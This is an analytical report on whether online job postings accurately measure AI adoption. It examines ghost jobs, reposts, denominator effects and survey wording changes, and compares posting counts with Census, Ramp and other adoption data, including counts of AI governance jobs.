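Subtracting hires from openings doesn't show how many postings go unfilled, because openings are counted at one point in time and hires over a whole month. The claim that nearly one in three postings leads to no hire relies on this subtraction. HR Dive describes a report by the careers site MyPerfectResume, which subtracted 5.2 million hires from the 7.4 million US openings in June 2025 and called the other 2.2 million unfilled. In a steady market, the same figures would appear if employers filled every job after 7.4 ÷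 5.2 = 1.4 months, or about six weeks. The gap could therefore exist without any ghost jobs, which are postings that employers don't intend to fill.

The same gap appears in letters that the US senator Ruben Gallego sent in June 2026. Gallego (2026) asked the Bureau of Labor Statistics whether it had studied the effect of ghost jobs on its vacancy survey, and argued that ghost jobs could meet the survey's criteria for an opening. Ng agrees, because an employer with an advertisement online could report that it was actively recruiting. The Congressional Research Service considers this unlikely if employers answer honestly. Survey answers are confidential, so a company can't use them to impress investors or applicants. This is a good reason to think that deliberate ghost jobs inflate online postings much more than official openings, and to use the official figures as a check on the total.

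The effect on the AI share depends on whether ghost jobs are more common among AI postings:

true AI share = s(1 − a) ÷ [s(1 − a) + (1 − s)(1 − b)],

where s is the measured AI share, a is the proportion of AI postings that are ghosts and b is the proportion among other postings. If a and b are equal, the measured share is correct, although the number of AI jobs is still too high. If s is 5%, a is 30% and b is 20%, the true share is 4.4%.

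The evidence conflicts on which industries have the most ghost jobs. Ng found the most signs of them in skilled fields such as software and publishing, and among the fewest in restaurants. That pattern would make the AI share of postings too high. In Greenhouse's data, food was among the industries with the most ghost jobs, along with construction, the arts and legal work, which would suggest a smaller error or one in the opposite direction.

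Ghost jobs can also distort trends if they become more or less common. In a theoretical model by Albrecht, Decreuse and Vroman (2017), firms create fewer jobs in bad times but renew their advertisements more often, so a larger share of listings are for jobs already filled. Data from Revelio Labs fit this only loosely. According to Built In's *Ghost Jobs*, they show fewer than four hires for every ten US postings in 2024, down from eight in January 2020. The ratio would also fall if employers advertised each job in more places or took longer to hire.

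Ontario's new rules may eventually provide better evidence of how many postings are not for existing vacancies. Employers covered by the law must state whether a posting is for an existing vacancy, meaning a position that a qualified candidate could fill imminently. Researchers could remove the postings that are not, or compare how common they are among AI jobs and other jobs. Employers make the declaration themselves and don't have to fill the vacancy, so the count of postings without one would probably be too low.

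### Reposts, agencies and standing advertisements

Data providers remove most copies of an advertisement, but they have more trouble when an employer advertises the same job again later. In *Application Flows*, Davis and Samaniego de la Parra (2024) found that advertisements on Dice.com, a US site for technology and other technical jobs, stayed up for a median of only seven days. How long an advertisement stayed up was a poor guide to how long the job remained vacant. An employer may therefore repost a hard-to-fill job after its advertisement disappears, so one job can produce several postings.

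Counting reposted jobs more than once would raise the AI share of postings if AI jobs take longer to fill than others. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 jobs are in AI, or 3%. If employers post each AI job twice and every other job once, and the data provider counts the repeat postings as new jobs because they are far enough apart, the AI share is 60 out of 1,030, or 5.8%. The provider could check for duplicates over a longer period, but then it might merge separate jobs. A consultancy that hires another AI engineer in the same city every three months, using the same advertisement, would seem to have hired only one.

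Staffing agencies can inflate counts of postings. An agency and its client may both advertise the same job, and software that compares employers' names won't recognise the two postings as duplicates. The Congressional Research Service notes that some agencies may also invent openings to show employers that they can attract good candidates. When an agency advertises a client's job, a count of firms adopting AI records the agency as the adopter and may miss the client.

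Some employers also keep a standing advertisement for workers they often need. Ng cites the owner of a company that makes parts for planes and the military, who kept one up all year because skilled workers were hard to find. The owner also paid a recruiting site $400 a month for three listings when she needed one hire, so the other two cost her nothing extra. Standing advertisements can make demand look higher than it is, since a small firm may hire nobody from one, or lower, since a large consultancy may hire fifty engineers from one.

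### Changes in the sources

A job site's counts can change when it includes different advertisements or adjusts its figures differently. SEEK switched from seasonally adjusted figures to trend estimates from the August 2025 data, and began including company listings that November. It warned readers not to compare the November report with earlier ones. Adding these companies changes the share of advertisements that mention AI unless they mention it as often as SEEK's other advertisers do.

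Different sites can also give very different results for the same country. According to Dynamic Business, the Australian employment software company Employment Hero found that AI-related postings on its platform had risen 607.9% in a year and made up 1.10% of new listings. On SEEK, AI-related postings rose 72.6% in the year to October 2026, and their share was 2.6%. If Employment Hero's total listings had stayed the same, its AI share a year earlier would have been only about 0.16%, and growth from such a low base can be very fast. If the platform attracted many new customers during the year, some of the increase would have come from its own growth.

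The following table gives the likely effect of each coverage problem on the AI share of postings, and what researchers can do about it.

| Problem | Likely effect on the AI share | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Employers don't advertise some jobs online | Too high, because the missing jobs are mostly less skilled | Weight occupations by official figures |
| Large employers use one template for many postings | Sudden jumps, usually upwards | Count firms as well as postings, and recalculate without the largest employers |
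| Ghost jobs | Too high if they are more common among AI jobs, which is uncertain | Remove postings with no existing vacancy where employers must declare this, and compare postings with hires |
| Reposts | Too high if AI jobs take longer to fill | Compare the text of advertisements over a longer period |
| Staffing agencies | Uncertain for postings, but counts of adopting firms miss the clients | Report agencies separately |
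| Standing advertisements | Too high or too low | Identify postings that employers renew continuously, and check them against hires |
| The site adds or drops sources | Depends on the advertisements involved | Use the same sources for every year, or recalculate earlier years |

### When other hiring falls

The AI share can rise without a single extra AI posting, because it also depends on the total number of postings. Its growth is

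growth in AI share = (1 + growth in AI postings) ÷ (1 + growth in all postings) − 1.

In October 2026, SEEK's advertisements that mentioned AI skills were up 72.6% from a year earlier, while all advertisements were down 6.4%. The share that mentioned AI skills therefore rose by about 84% (1.726 ÷ 0.936 − 1) to 2.6%, which implies it was about 1.4% a year earlier.

| | October 2025 | October 2026 | October 2026 if the total had not fallen |
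|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All advertisements (October 2025 = 100,000) | 100,000 | 93,600 | 100,000 |
| Advertisements mentioning AI skills | 1,410 | 2,434 | 2,434 |
| AI share | 1.41% | 2.60% | 2.43% |

Most of the increase in the AI share came from growth in AI advertisements, which alone would have raised the share by 1.02 percentage points. The fall in other hiring added 0.17 points. This second effect could be much larger in a deep recession. If the total number of advertisements fell by 30% and the number of AI advertisements stayed the same, the AI share would rise by 43%.

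In New Zealand, according to SEEK, the AI share of job advertisements fell as the labour market cooled after the pandemic. The share stopped falling in 2023, while the number of AI advertisements was still declining and the total was declining quickly. The number of AI advertisements began to grow again only in 2024, so a reader who saw only the share might have dated the recovery in AI hiring too early.

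When total postings rise instead, the AI share grows less than the number of AI postings. Axios reported that US postings mentioning AI on Indeed were up 134% from February 2020, while all postings were up 6%. The AI share therefore rose by about 121%. Publishing the number of postings with the share lets readers see both changes.

A change in the mix of occupations can change the share of advertisements that mention AI, even after controlling for the total number of advertisements. SEEK found AI skills in 15.5% of information and communication technology advertisements. If this industry places 8% of all advertisements, and 1.5% of the rest mention AI, the overall share is 2.6%. If other industries then cut their hiring until technology places 10% of the total, the share rises to 2.9%, even though employers in each industry are no more likely to ask for AI skills. To remove this effect, researchers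 can calculate the AI share within each industry or occupation and combine the results using the same weights every year.

The mix of jobs advertised on SEEK was changing. Dynamic Business reports that in the year to October, advertisements fell by 13.6% for the jobs most exposed to automation and by 4.5% for the least exposed. This could raise or lower the share of advertisements that mention AI, because some jobs, such as those in marketing, can be easy to automate and also mention AI often.

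Separate monthly reports may not be comparable, because SEEK adds new AI terms as they become relevant. SEEK's AI share was 1.9% in May 2026, according to Dynamic Business, and rose by about 37% in the five months to October. AI advertisements grew by 2.9% in May and 3.6% in October, but five months of growth at 3.6% would total about 19%. Growth may have been faster in the months between, but the new terms could also explain some of the difference.

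SEEK's chief economist, Blair Chapman, blamed the fall in total advertisements on rising inflation and higher interest rates, according to Morningstar's *Australian Job Ads Cooled in October, SEEK Says* (2026). The official vacancy survey gives this some support. In the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *AI has low impact on job vacancies in August* (2026), about 82% of businesses reported that AI had no effect on their vacancies, 4% that it had reduced them and under 1% that it had increased them. These are percentages of businesses, so the effect on the number of vacancies could be greater if the 4% included many large employers.

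In information media and telecommunications, 16% of businesses reported fewer vacancies because of AI, so AI use may have caused part of the fall in that industry's total postings. If a company stops posting some jobs because AI software now does the work, AI jobs become a larger share of its remaining postings. A researcher who holds total postings constant would then remove some of the evidence of adoption.

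## How well do postings agree with other measures of AI adoption?

Job postings identify far fewer AI-using firms than surveys do, but the two broadly agree on which occupations and industries use AI most. Both show AI use rising, though at different rates. There seems to be no published test of whether the rise appears in postings before it appears in surveys.

A measure can do well on one of these points and badly on another. For example, a thermometer that always reads ten degrees too low still shows which day was hottest.

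### The share of firms that use AI

*AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026), by two economists at the US Federal Reserve Board, makes one of the few direct comparisons. It found that 5.5% of firms in Lightcast's data had an AI-related posting in 2025. About 10% of businesses reported using AI in the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Indeed Hiring Lab found almost the same share of firms with a posting that mentions AI, 5.7% in November 2025, but compared it with a survey figure of about 17%.

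The survey figures differ because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It had asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services", and it now asks about use "in any of its business functions". If every firm with an AI posting also used AI, the same postings would cover 55% of AI users under the old wording and about a third under the new one.

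Even these proportions are probably too high. Liu and Webber counted a firm if it had posted an AI job at any time in the year, while the survey question covers a two-week period. Posting data also leave out firms that aren't hiring, many of which are small. Neither comparison matched individual firms, so some firms with AI postings may not have been using AI.

The latest survey figure is higher still, with 25.0% of US businesses using AI and 28.2% expecting to be using it within six months, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Both firm-level posting figures stop in 2025, so they can't show whether the gap has widened.

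### The survey's own break

The Census Bureau's old question about AI use confused some respondents, according to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. Some told the bureau that they didn't see their business as a producer of goods or services. Others answered no, then described using AI for hiring, accounting or project management. Ramp, which sells company payment cards, had long argued that the official figure was too low. Its article also mentions a Census economist who opposed changing the question because that would end a data series that began in 2023.

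The Census Bureau designed the narrow wording to capture significant uses of AI, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). That wording is arguably the fairer benchmark for specialist postings, while the new wording better matches counts that include any job in which people use AI tools.

Changing the question also altered the comparison between industries. Allen found that reported use rose by 47% (10.6 percentage points) in professional services and by 159% (7.5 points) in manufacturing. These figures imply increases from about 23% to 33% in professional services and from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing. Manufacturing's rate was therefore about a fifth of that in professional services before the change and more than a third after it. The factor of 1.8 that joins the old national series to the new one would be too high for professional services and too low for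 manufacturing.

Low response rates are another weakness. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) puts the average response rate for the AI questions at 16%. According to Allen, by the end of 2025 each round got about 20,000 responses from a panel of 200,000 businesses, or roughly 10%, and a tenth of respondents didn't know whether their business used AI. The Census Bureau weights the answers to correct for non-response, but weighting can't fully correct the result if firms that use AI are more willing to answer than similar firms that don't.

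### Other surveys and spending data

Other sources give much higher figures. Allen reports that 41% of US workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, based on individuals' responses to the Real-Time Population Survey. Firms employing 78% of the workforce had adopted AI, based on executives' responses to the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty.

Allen attributes much of the gap between these surveys and the Census figure to firm size. The Census figure counts every firm equally, while the executive survey weights each firm by its number of employees. Firms with at least 250 employees use AI the most, and they make up only 0.9% of US firms but 56% of employment. However, when *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weighted the Census answers by employment, the figure rose only from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 of the 60 points between the Census survey and the executive survey.

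The remaining 46 points must come from other differences, such as who answers and what they count as use. Allen suggests that senior leaders may feel pressure to report using AI. They may also count very light use. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, by Dodini and Smith, reports a similar share, two-thirds of firms, from a Texas survey in May 2026.

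Unlike survey answers, spending records don't depend on what a manager remembers or how a question is worded. Ramp counts a business as an AI user if it paid for any AI product, even a single chatbot subscription. By this measure, 46.6% of its customers were AI users in December 2025. The index misses free tools, and Ramp says it probably undercounts Google's Gemini because many companies get it as part of their office software. The main problem is that Ramp's customers are not a random sample of US businesses.

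The following figures all come from 2025 or the first weeks of 2026.

| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---:|
| Liu and Webber | Firms with an AI posting during the year | 5.5% |
| Indeed Hiring Lab | Firms with a posting that mentions AI | 5.7% |
| Census survey, old wording | Businesses using AI to produce goods or services | 10% |
| Census survey, new wording | Businesses using AI in any function | 18% |
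| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | The same, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers using generative AI at work | 41% |
| Ramp | Ramp customers paying for AI | 46.6% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Firms using AI, weighted by employment | 78% |

Postings give the lowest figures, but the others differ so much that there is no agreed level for postings to match.

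### Which occupations and industries lead

Postings do better at ranking occupations by AI use. In *How Generative AI Adoption Alters the Demand for Cognitive and Social Skills*, Gulati, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) calculated the share of 2024 postings in each broad occupation group, such as computing or sales, that named a generative AI skill or product. They compared it with the share of workers in that group who reported using generative AI in a national survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming. The correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two shares rose together in a perfect straight line and 0 that they had no linear relationship.

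A correlation of 0.72 means that postings account for about half of the variation in AI use between occupation groups (0.72 squared is 0.52). Predicting a group's AI use from its postings, instead of assuming that every group is average, would reduce the typical error by only about 30%. If both shares follow a bell curve, the group with more AI postings in a random pair would also have more AI use about three times in four. Because the US classification has only 23 such groups, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.4 and 0.9.

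Some of the unexplained half is probably error in the survey, and some is AI use that employers don't mention in postings. The sample may also contribute, because it covers only 595 public companies that had posted at least one generative AI job. A teacher who plans lessons with a chatbot would appear in the survey, but the school district's postings would not be in the sample because districts aren't public companies.

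Gulati and colleagues found an almost identical correlation, 0.724, between postings and a published prediction of how much AI could help with each group's tasks. Postings therefore match a forecast made from job descriptions about as closely as they match workers' reports of what they do. Nearly any measure of AI will put computing near the top and manual work near the bottom. A harder test would be whether postings rank accountants, lawyers and marketing staff correctly, but the groups are too broad to test this.

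*Organizational Technology Ladders* compared postings with earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with investors. A language model identified passages about a company's own use of generative AI, excluding general remarks about trends and descriptions of products for customers, and another step checked that the quoted evidence appeared in the transcript. Across industries, the share of firms that had adopted generative AI, according to their calls, explained 45% of the variation in the share that mentioned it in a posting, a correlation of about 0.67. The paper treats this as evidence about which firms are more likely to use AI, not about how many do. Earnings calls are a less independent check on postings than a survey would be, because a company that wants to seem advanced can mention AI to both investors and applicants.

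Annual reports give similar results. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score large US companies' reports for AI adoption. Industry averages of these scores correlated at 0.76 with the Census survey for 2023–24, and their correlation with Ramp's spending data rose from 0.72 in 2023 to 0.87 in 2025.

These correlations are less impressive than they look because the ranking of broad sectors hardly changes. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) found that, across 19 sectors, the share of firms using AI in 2017 had a correlation of 0.89 with the share in 2025–26, so even the 2017 survey is a good guide to which sectors lead today. In the 2017 data, AI use also had a correlation of 0.92 with cloud computing use, so a measure that ranked sectors by how digital they were would have seemed to measure AI use.

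Agreement was much weaker at a finer level. Gan used the share of an industry's 2016 workforce in AI-specialist occupations. This measures headcount, but it covers many of the same people that employers try to recruit through specialist postings. Across 45 industries, the share had a correlation of 0.57 with later AI use in the Census survey, but among industries within the same sector the correlation was only 0.21. Missing data explain some of the weak correlation, since the official statistics suppress small numbers and the recorded share was zero in 158 of 198 industries. The result is still a reason to be careful about using specialist hiring to compare similar industries, such as two kinds of manufacturer.

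Postings can also rank sectors correctly but exaggerate the gap between them. In Stanford HAI's figures for 2025, AI skills were about eight times as common in the information sector's postings as in retail's. In the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 39.7% of information businesses and about 14% of retailers used AI, a ratio of less than three to one. Usage data also show the information sector's lead. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that businesses connecting their software to Anthropic's model Claude used it mainly for tasks typical of that sector.

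### Large and small firms

Almost 90% of the AI postings on Indeed in 2025 came from 1% of hiring firms. When Indeed Hiring Lab ranked firms by their total number of postings, 1.3% of firms in the bottom third had a posting that mentioned AI, compared with 2.0% in the middle third, 11.1% in the top third and 49.9% in the top 1%.

AI use rises much less steeply with firm size in the Census survey. In spring 2026, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, as did 32% of those with 100 to 249 and just under 20% of those with four or fewer. The largest firms were about twice as likely as the smallest to use AI, while on Indeed the top third of firms were more than eight times as likely as the bottom third to mention it.

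Firms with at least 250 employees make up about 1% of US firms, so they can be roughly compared with Indeed's top 1%. The two groups aren't the same, since Indeed's consists of the heaviest advertisers, which are probably larger employers on average. Among these large firms, postings give a higher figure than the survey, 49.9% against 37%, so the overall shortfall in postings seems to come from smaller firms. Postings therefore don't necessarily understate AI adoption everywhere. By Yu and colleagues' stricter standard, only 21% of S&P 500 companies were using AI in production or had integrated it deeply in 2025.

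Some of Indeed's steep slope follows from the way it counts. The more advertisements a firm posts, the more chances it has to mention AI:

probability of at least one AI posting = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ,

where q is the chance that any one posting mentions AI and n is the number of postings. If q is 1% at every firm, a firm with two postings has a 2% chance of counting as an adopter, one with 50 has a 39% chance, and one with 500 is almost certain to count. The large firms in this example are no keener on AI than the small ones.

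The 90% figure is also hard to interpret because Indeed doesn't give the same firms' share of all postings. If that share were 60%, AI hiring would be only moderately more concentrated than other hiring. Indeed warns that the benefits of AI may be reaching only a few large employers. Its data support this for AI hiring, but the survey suggests that AI use is much more widespread. Allen notes that young firms, which are often small, tend to be active users of AI.

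Even two sources of posting data can give different figures for how much an adopting firm hires for AI. Indeed found that on average more than 40% of an adopting firm's postings mentioned AI in late 2025, up from 25% in 2018. In Liu and Webber's Lightcast data, the average was 8.6% among firms that had ever posted an AI job. Their average seems to include months in which those firms posted no AI jobs, and Lightcast's skill labels differ from Indeed's keywords. Indeed's average also weights all adopting firms equally, so a firm whose only posting mentions AI counts as 100%.

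### Does AI adoption reduce later postings?

Liu and Webber's main question was whether firms post fewer jobs after adopting AI. They used data from September 2023 to November 2025 to estimate

log of new postings = constant + β × AI adoption k months earlier + firm or industry characteristics + effect of the month + remainder,

for k of 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. A negative β would mean that AI adoption tends to precede a fall in postings.

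They first measured adoption with the Census survey's figures on current and planned AI use in 72 industries. Seven of the eight estimates of β were positive, but only one, for planned use one month earlier, was statistically significant. Eight independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about a third of the time. For current use six months earlier, β was −0.03, with a standard error of 0.19. That is compatible with anything from about 4% fewer postings to 3% more in an industry where AI use rose by ten percentage points more than elsewhere. The industry estimates therefore give no sign of a large fall in hiring but can't exclude a modest one.

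In the second version, Liu and Webber measured adoption by the share of a firm's own postings that asked for AI or machine learning. With more than a million firms, these estimates were far more precise. β was 0.082 after one month, 0.028 after six and almost zero after twelve. The average firm's AI share was only 1.6%, so they calculate that AI would have raised postings in 2025 by 0.04% to 0.13% even if the whole relationship were causal, which they don't claim. The fading estimate suggests a recruitment drive, in which an expanding firm advertises AI jobs and other jobs within a few months of each other.

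Liu and Webber conclude that AI did not contribute, even modestly, to the slowdown in US postings after the pandemic recovery. AlbanyCEO's *New Data Challenges AI Job Loss Narrative* (2026) describes a study of 155 million postings that also found no link between AI adoption and a decline in total postings. But the firm-level test counts companies that buy AI without advertising for AI skills as non-adopters, so any cuts in their hiring make adopters' hiring look stronger by comparison. The industry-level test avoids this problem but is much less precise.

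Liu and Webber acknowledge that total postings can also stay level while some jobs disappear. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites a study by Chen, Srinivasan and Zakerinia in which US postings for routine jobs fell by 13% after ChatGPT's release, while those for analytical, technical and creative jobs rose by 20%. It also cites Revelio Labs' finding that firms that had adopted AI were increasing their headcount faster than other firms in August 2026, although postings in the occupations most exposed to AI were 29% below those in the least exposed. This fits Hosseini and Lichtinger's finding that adopters cut junior jobs while their senior employment kept growing.

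In a Census supplement from the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment, 2.3% said it had increased it and 2.0% said it had reduced it (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). But Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs found, in more recent data, weaker payroll growth in the parts of the economy outside manufacturing that used more AI. This doesn't show that AI was the cause, but the data cover most of 2026, when AI use rose quickly, and Liu and Webber's data end before then.

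### Growth over time

Surveys and postings both show AI spreading, but neither consistently shows faster growth than the other. The table compares them over two roughly matching periods, one before the Census Bureau changed its survey question and one after.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Firms with an AI posting on Indeed | 3.9%, start of 2024 | 5.7%, November 2025 | 46% |
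| Businesses using AI, old Census wording | About 5%, winter 2023–24 | About 10%, October 2025 | About 100% |
| Indeed postings that mention AI | 4.2%, December 2025 | 5.4%, April 2026 | 29% |
| Businesses using AI, new Census wording | About 18%, December 2025 | 19.8%, early May 2026 | About 10% |

The survey figure grew about twice as fast as the posting figure in the first period. In the second, the posting figure grew about three times as fast as the survey figure, although this compares a share of postings with a share of firms. Multiplying the growth in postings by a fixed factor would therefore have given a wrong estimate of growth in use for at least one period.

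The AI share of Indeed postings was a particularly poor guide to adoption between 2022 and mid-2025. In June 2025 it was still below its 2022 peak, although AI use in the Census survey had more than doubled since autumn 2023. In a different collection of postings, used in the study that AlbanyCEO describes, the AI share roughly quadrupled, from 0.28% in 2022 to 1.13% in 2025. Because the posting sources disagree so much, a match between one of them and the survey could be coincidence.

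AI postings grew by nearly 29% a year over 15 years, while all postings grew by 11% a year, according to a Brookings analysis of Lightcast data reported by CBS News. The AI share of postings therefore grew by about 16% a year.

### Do postings move first?

No published study appears to have tested whether AI postings rise before AI use does, as measured by surveys, spending records or usage data. Liu and Webber's time lags run from AI adoption to later postings of every kind, so they don't test this. It seems reasonable to expect postings to give early warning of adoption, since a firm has to recruit engineers before they can build anything.

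The German experiment in *Beliefs about Bots* tested whether plans to adopt AI led to changes in job postings. The share of tax advisers planning to adopt AI rose by 9.4 percentage points, but their vacancy postings didn't change over the next four months. The experiment doesn't show whether the firms that did advertise went on to use more AI.

Liu and Webber's industry data contain most of what a direct test would need. For each industry, a researcher could estimate

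AI use now = industry effect + effect of the month + a × earlier AI use + b × earlier AI postings + remainder.

If b were positive, postings would help predict future use even after accounting for past use. The researcher would also need to swap the two measures to test whether use predicts postings. Postings probably precede use in some cases and follow it in others. An advertisement for an engineer to build an AI system should come before the system is in use, while one asking an office manager to know Microsoft Copilot probably comes after the office has bought it. Combining the two kinds of posting could hide any tendency of the first kind to precede use.

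The available data make such a test difficult. The old Census series lasted only about two years, which leaves few independent observations for a lag of six or twelve months. Both series also rose for most of that time, and two rising series can seem to predict each other even if they are unrelated. The new Census series has run for only about a year.

A rough comparison of turning points doesn't suggest that job postings rise before adoption does. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fitted two straight lines to the old Census series and found that growth in adoption rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024. The AI share of postings on Indeed didn't pass its 2022 peak until the second half of 2025. This evidence is weak because Poleg picked the break date to fit the data and calls the result exploratory. The slump in technology hiring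 may also have hidden an earlier rise in postings.

Postings would also have to predict AI adoption better than businesses' own expectations do. The Census survey asks businesses whether they expect to use AI in six months, and their answers have become fairly accurate. TechInformed describes a study by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared these expectations with later results. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% over six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026. More recently, businesses have underestimated their use. Lichtenberg's figures imply a forecast of 22.7% for late 2026, 2.3 points below the actual result.

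Even if job postings don't change before other measures of AI adoption do, they can show a change sooner because they reach the databases within a day or two. This advantage is small over the Census survey, which publishes every two weeks, but much larger over an annual survey such as McKinsey's, where a change in AI use may not appear in the results for a year.

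## Do postings show how much ordinary firms invest in AI security and governance?

Job postings show that more employers want people who can govern AI systems or protect them from attack, but not how much firms spend on this work. Published counts of AI governance postings differ about tenfold, mainly because researchers search for different words. In cybersecurity, one large source shows the number of postings rising and another does not.

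### Two counts of governance jobs

Few people who handle AI rules and risks at a company have "AI governance" in their job title, so researchers look for mentions of that work in the text of postings. Wiese, Subbu Rathinam and colleagues (2025), in *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market*, used Lightcast's US data for 2018 to 2023. They selected the 4,457,851 postings that listed at least one of 72 AI skills, then searched them for 30 ethics terms and 58 governance terms.

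To build the two lists, the researchers asked the language model GPT-4 for ideas, added terms from earlier research and revised the result after expert review. Their examples include fairness, transparency and privacy for ethics, and compliance, risk management, oversight and stakeholder engagement for governance. Their contract with Lightcast prevented them from publishing the full lists, so nobody else can repeat the count exactly.

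The search found 388,107 postings with an ethics term and 367,439 with a governance term, including 114,913 with both. Wiese and colleagues report that the share of AI postings with these skills rose from around 6% in 2018 to around 10% in 2023. Those percentages seem to describe ethics and governance separately. Over the whole period, 8.7% of AI postings had an ethics term and 8.2% had a governance term, both within the 6% to 10% range, but about 14% had at least one of the two, which is above it.

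Some of the increase in the share came from a fall in other AI hiring. AI postings nearly doubled between 2018 and 2022, then fell almost to their 2018 level in 2023, while ethics and governance postings held up better. Because the total number of AI postings was similar in 2018 and 2023, the number of ethics or governance postings must have grown by roughly two-thirds over the five years. The rise in the share during 2023 was due more to the slump in AI hiring than to growth in ethics or governance hiring.

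Indeed Hiring Lab published a much lower figure in June 2025. It searched AI postings in 22 countries for phrases such as "responsible AI", "ethical AI", "AI governance" and "AI safety", in English and the local languages. The share of AI postings containing such a phrase, averaged across the countries, rose from almost nothing in 2019 to 0.9% in 2025. In the year to March 2025, the share was 1.7% in the Netherlands, 1.2% in the United Kingdom and 1% in the United States.

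### Why one figure is ten times the other

The countries covered can't explain the gap, because Indeed's US figure is also about a tenth of Wiese and colleagues' figure. Timing can't either, since Indeed's figure is more recent and both shares were rising. Indeed's definition of an AI posting is probably looser, which would lower its percentage. But AI postings were under 3.3% of Indeed's US total in early 2025 and roughly 1.5% to 2% of Lightcast's in the earlier study, so a looser definition could account for a factor of about two at most.

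The main cause is the choice of ethics and governance terms. Other researchers who counted explicit AI ethics and governance skills in Lightcast's US data got results much closer to Indeed's.

| Source | Data | What counts | Share of AI postings |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Wiese and colleagues | Lightcast, US, 2023 | Ethics or governance terms, including "privacy" and "compliance" | About 10% |
| Stanford HAI | Lightcast, US, 2025 | Skills in the "AI ethics, governance, and regulations" cluster | About 2% |
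| Hiring Lab | Indeed, US, year to March 2025 | Phrases such as "responsible AI" | 1% |
| Lightcast and OECD study cited by O'Kane | Lightcast, US | Terms such as "responsible AI" and "AI ethics" | 0.5% |

The Stanford HAI figure is the cluster's share of all US postings (0.05%) divided by the share that listed any AI skill (2.56%). That 0.05% was roughly 19,000 postings in 2025. Wiese and colleagues put annual demand for AI ethics and governance skills at more than 100,000 postings.

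Suppose a bank advertises for a data scientist to build credit models and asks for knowledge of risk management. The broad search counts this posting, though the risk may be that borrowers don't repay. It also counts a hospital's posting for a machine learning engineer who must comply with patient privacy law. That job involves some responsibility for how the hospital uses data, but the hospital would have required the same compliance before it used AI.

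Wiese and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully separate specialists in AI ethics or governance from people for whom it is a small part of the job. Their 10% therefore measures how often employers want AI staff who also know about subjects such as privacy, fairness or compliance. It is a reasonable guide for a university deciding what to teach data scientists, which is one of its intended uses, but it would greatly overestimate the share of AI jobs that exist to govern AI.

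An older study of US postings had a similar problem. *U.S. Demand for Talent at the Intersection of AI and Cybersecurity*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted a job as a security job if its posting listed at least one of a set of security skills. When the researchers read some of the results, they found many that clearly had nothing to do with security, and they removed most of these by excluding five career areas. They also warned that a skill in the data had only appeared somewhere in the job description. The employer may not have required it, or may have wanted only basic knowledge.

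Hiring Lab's 0.9% is the share of AI postings that use responsible AI terms. It misses a "model risk manager" whose posting uses none of those terms, and it can include a sales job at a company that describes itself as committed to responsible AI. Hiring Lab found similar patterns in job titles, which suggests that such company descriptions didn't create the trend, though they may still have raised the share.

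Both percentages start from AI postings, so they leave out governance staff whose postings mention no AI skill or keyword. For example, a compliance officer may spend half the week reviewing contracts with AI suppliers, but the job posting may mention only "third-party risk".

The two studies' results are more similar on which fields have the most demand. In the Lightcast data, finance and insurance had the highest share of postings with AI ethics skills and the highest share with AI governance skills, followed by the information sector. On Indeed, law had the highest share of US AI postings with responsible AI phrases, at 3.5%, followed by banking and finance and by research and development, both at 2.3%. Finance is highly regulated and already employs many people to manage risk, so it makes sense that it ranks near the top under either definition. A broad search is also most likely to count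 ordinary compliance work in finance.

Computing jobs rank high in one study and low in the other because the studies used different denominators. Wiese and colleagues measured the share of all postings in an occupation that listed AI ethics skills, which was nearly 5% for computer and information research scientists in 2023. Hiring Lab measured the share of AI postings only. So many postings for computer scientists are AI postings that even a low rate of ethics terms among them can produce a high share of all postings in the occupation.

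Both studies found growth, and so did others. In SEEK's Australian data, mentions of AI ethics and governance rose 159.6% in a year. The AI Workforce Consortium, a group of technology and training companies, reported that demand for AI governance skills across 50 technology jobs had risen 150%. Growth rates this high are easy to reach when the starting number is very small.

Job posting data can't support Hiring Lab's further suggestion that companies are still investing too little in reducing AI risks if the best level is above the current 1%. A company with one governance specialist for every fifty AI engineers may reduce risk more than a company with five, if its specialist can stop any project and nobody reads the policies the other five write. A company may also advertise no governance jobs because it filled them years ago.

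### Regulation or reputation?

Hiring Lab found no correlation between the share of a country's AI postings that mention responsible AI and several measures of national AI regulation from Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool. It described the shares in the Netherlands, Switzerland and Sweden as relatively high, although those countries scored low on regulation, and the share in the United Kingdom as middling, although it scored higher.

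Hiring Lab suggests that companies may mention responsible AI to improve their reputation with customers and recruits, whether or not a law requires anything of them. Multinational companies also publish similar advertisements in several countries, which would spread the same phrases to places with very different laws. Both explanations are plausible, but Hiring Lab didn't test either. One test would be to compare the same employer's advertisements in different countries. If they were nearly identical, the employer's own policy would matter more than national law.

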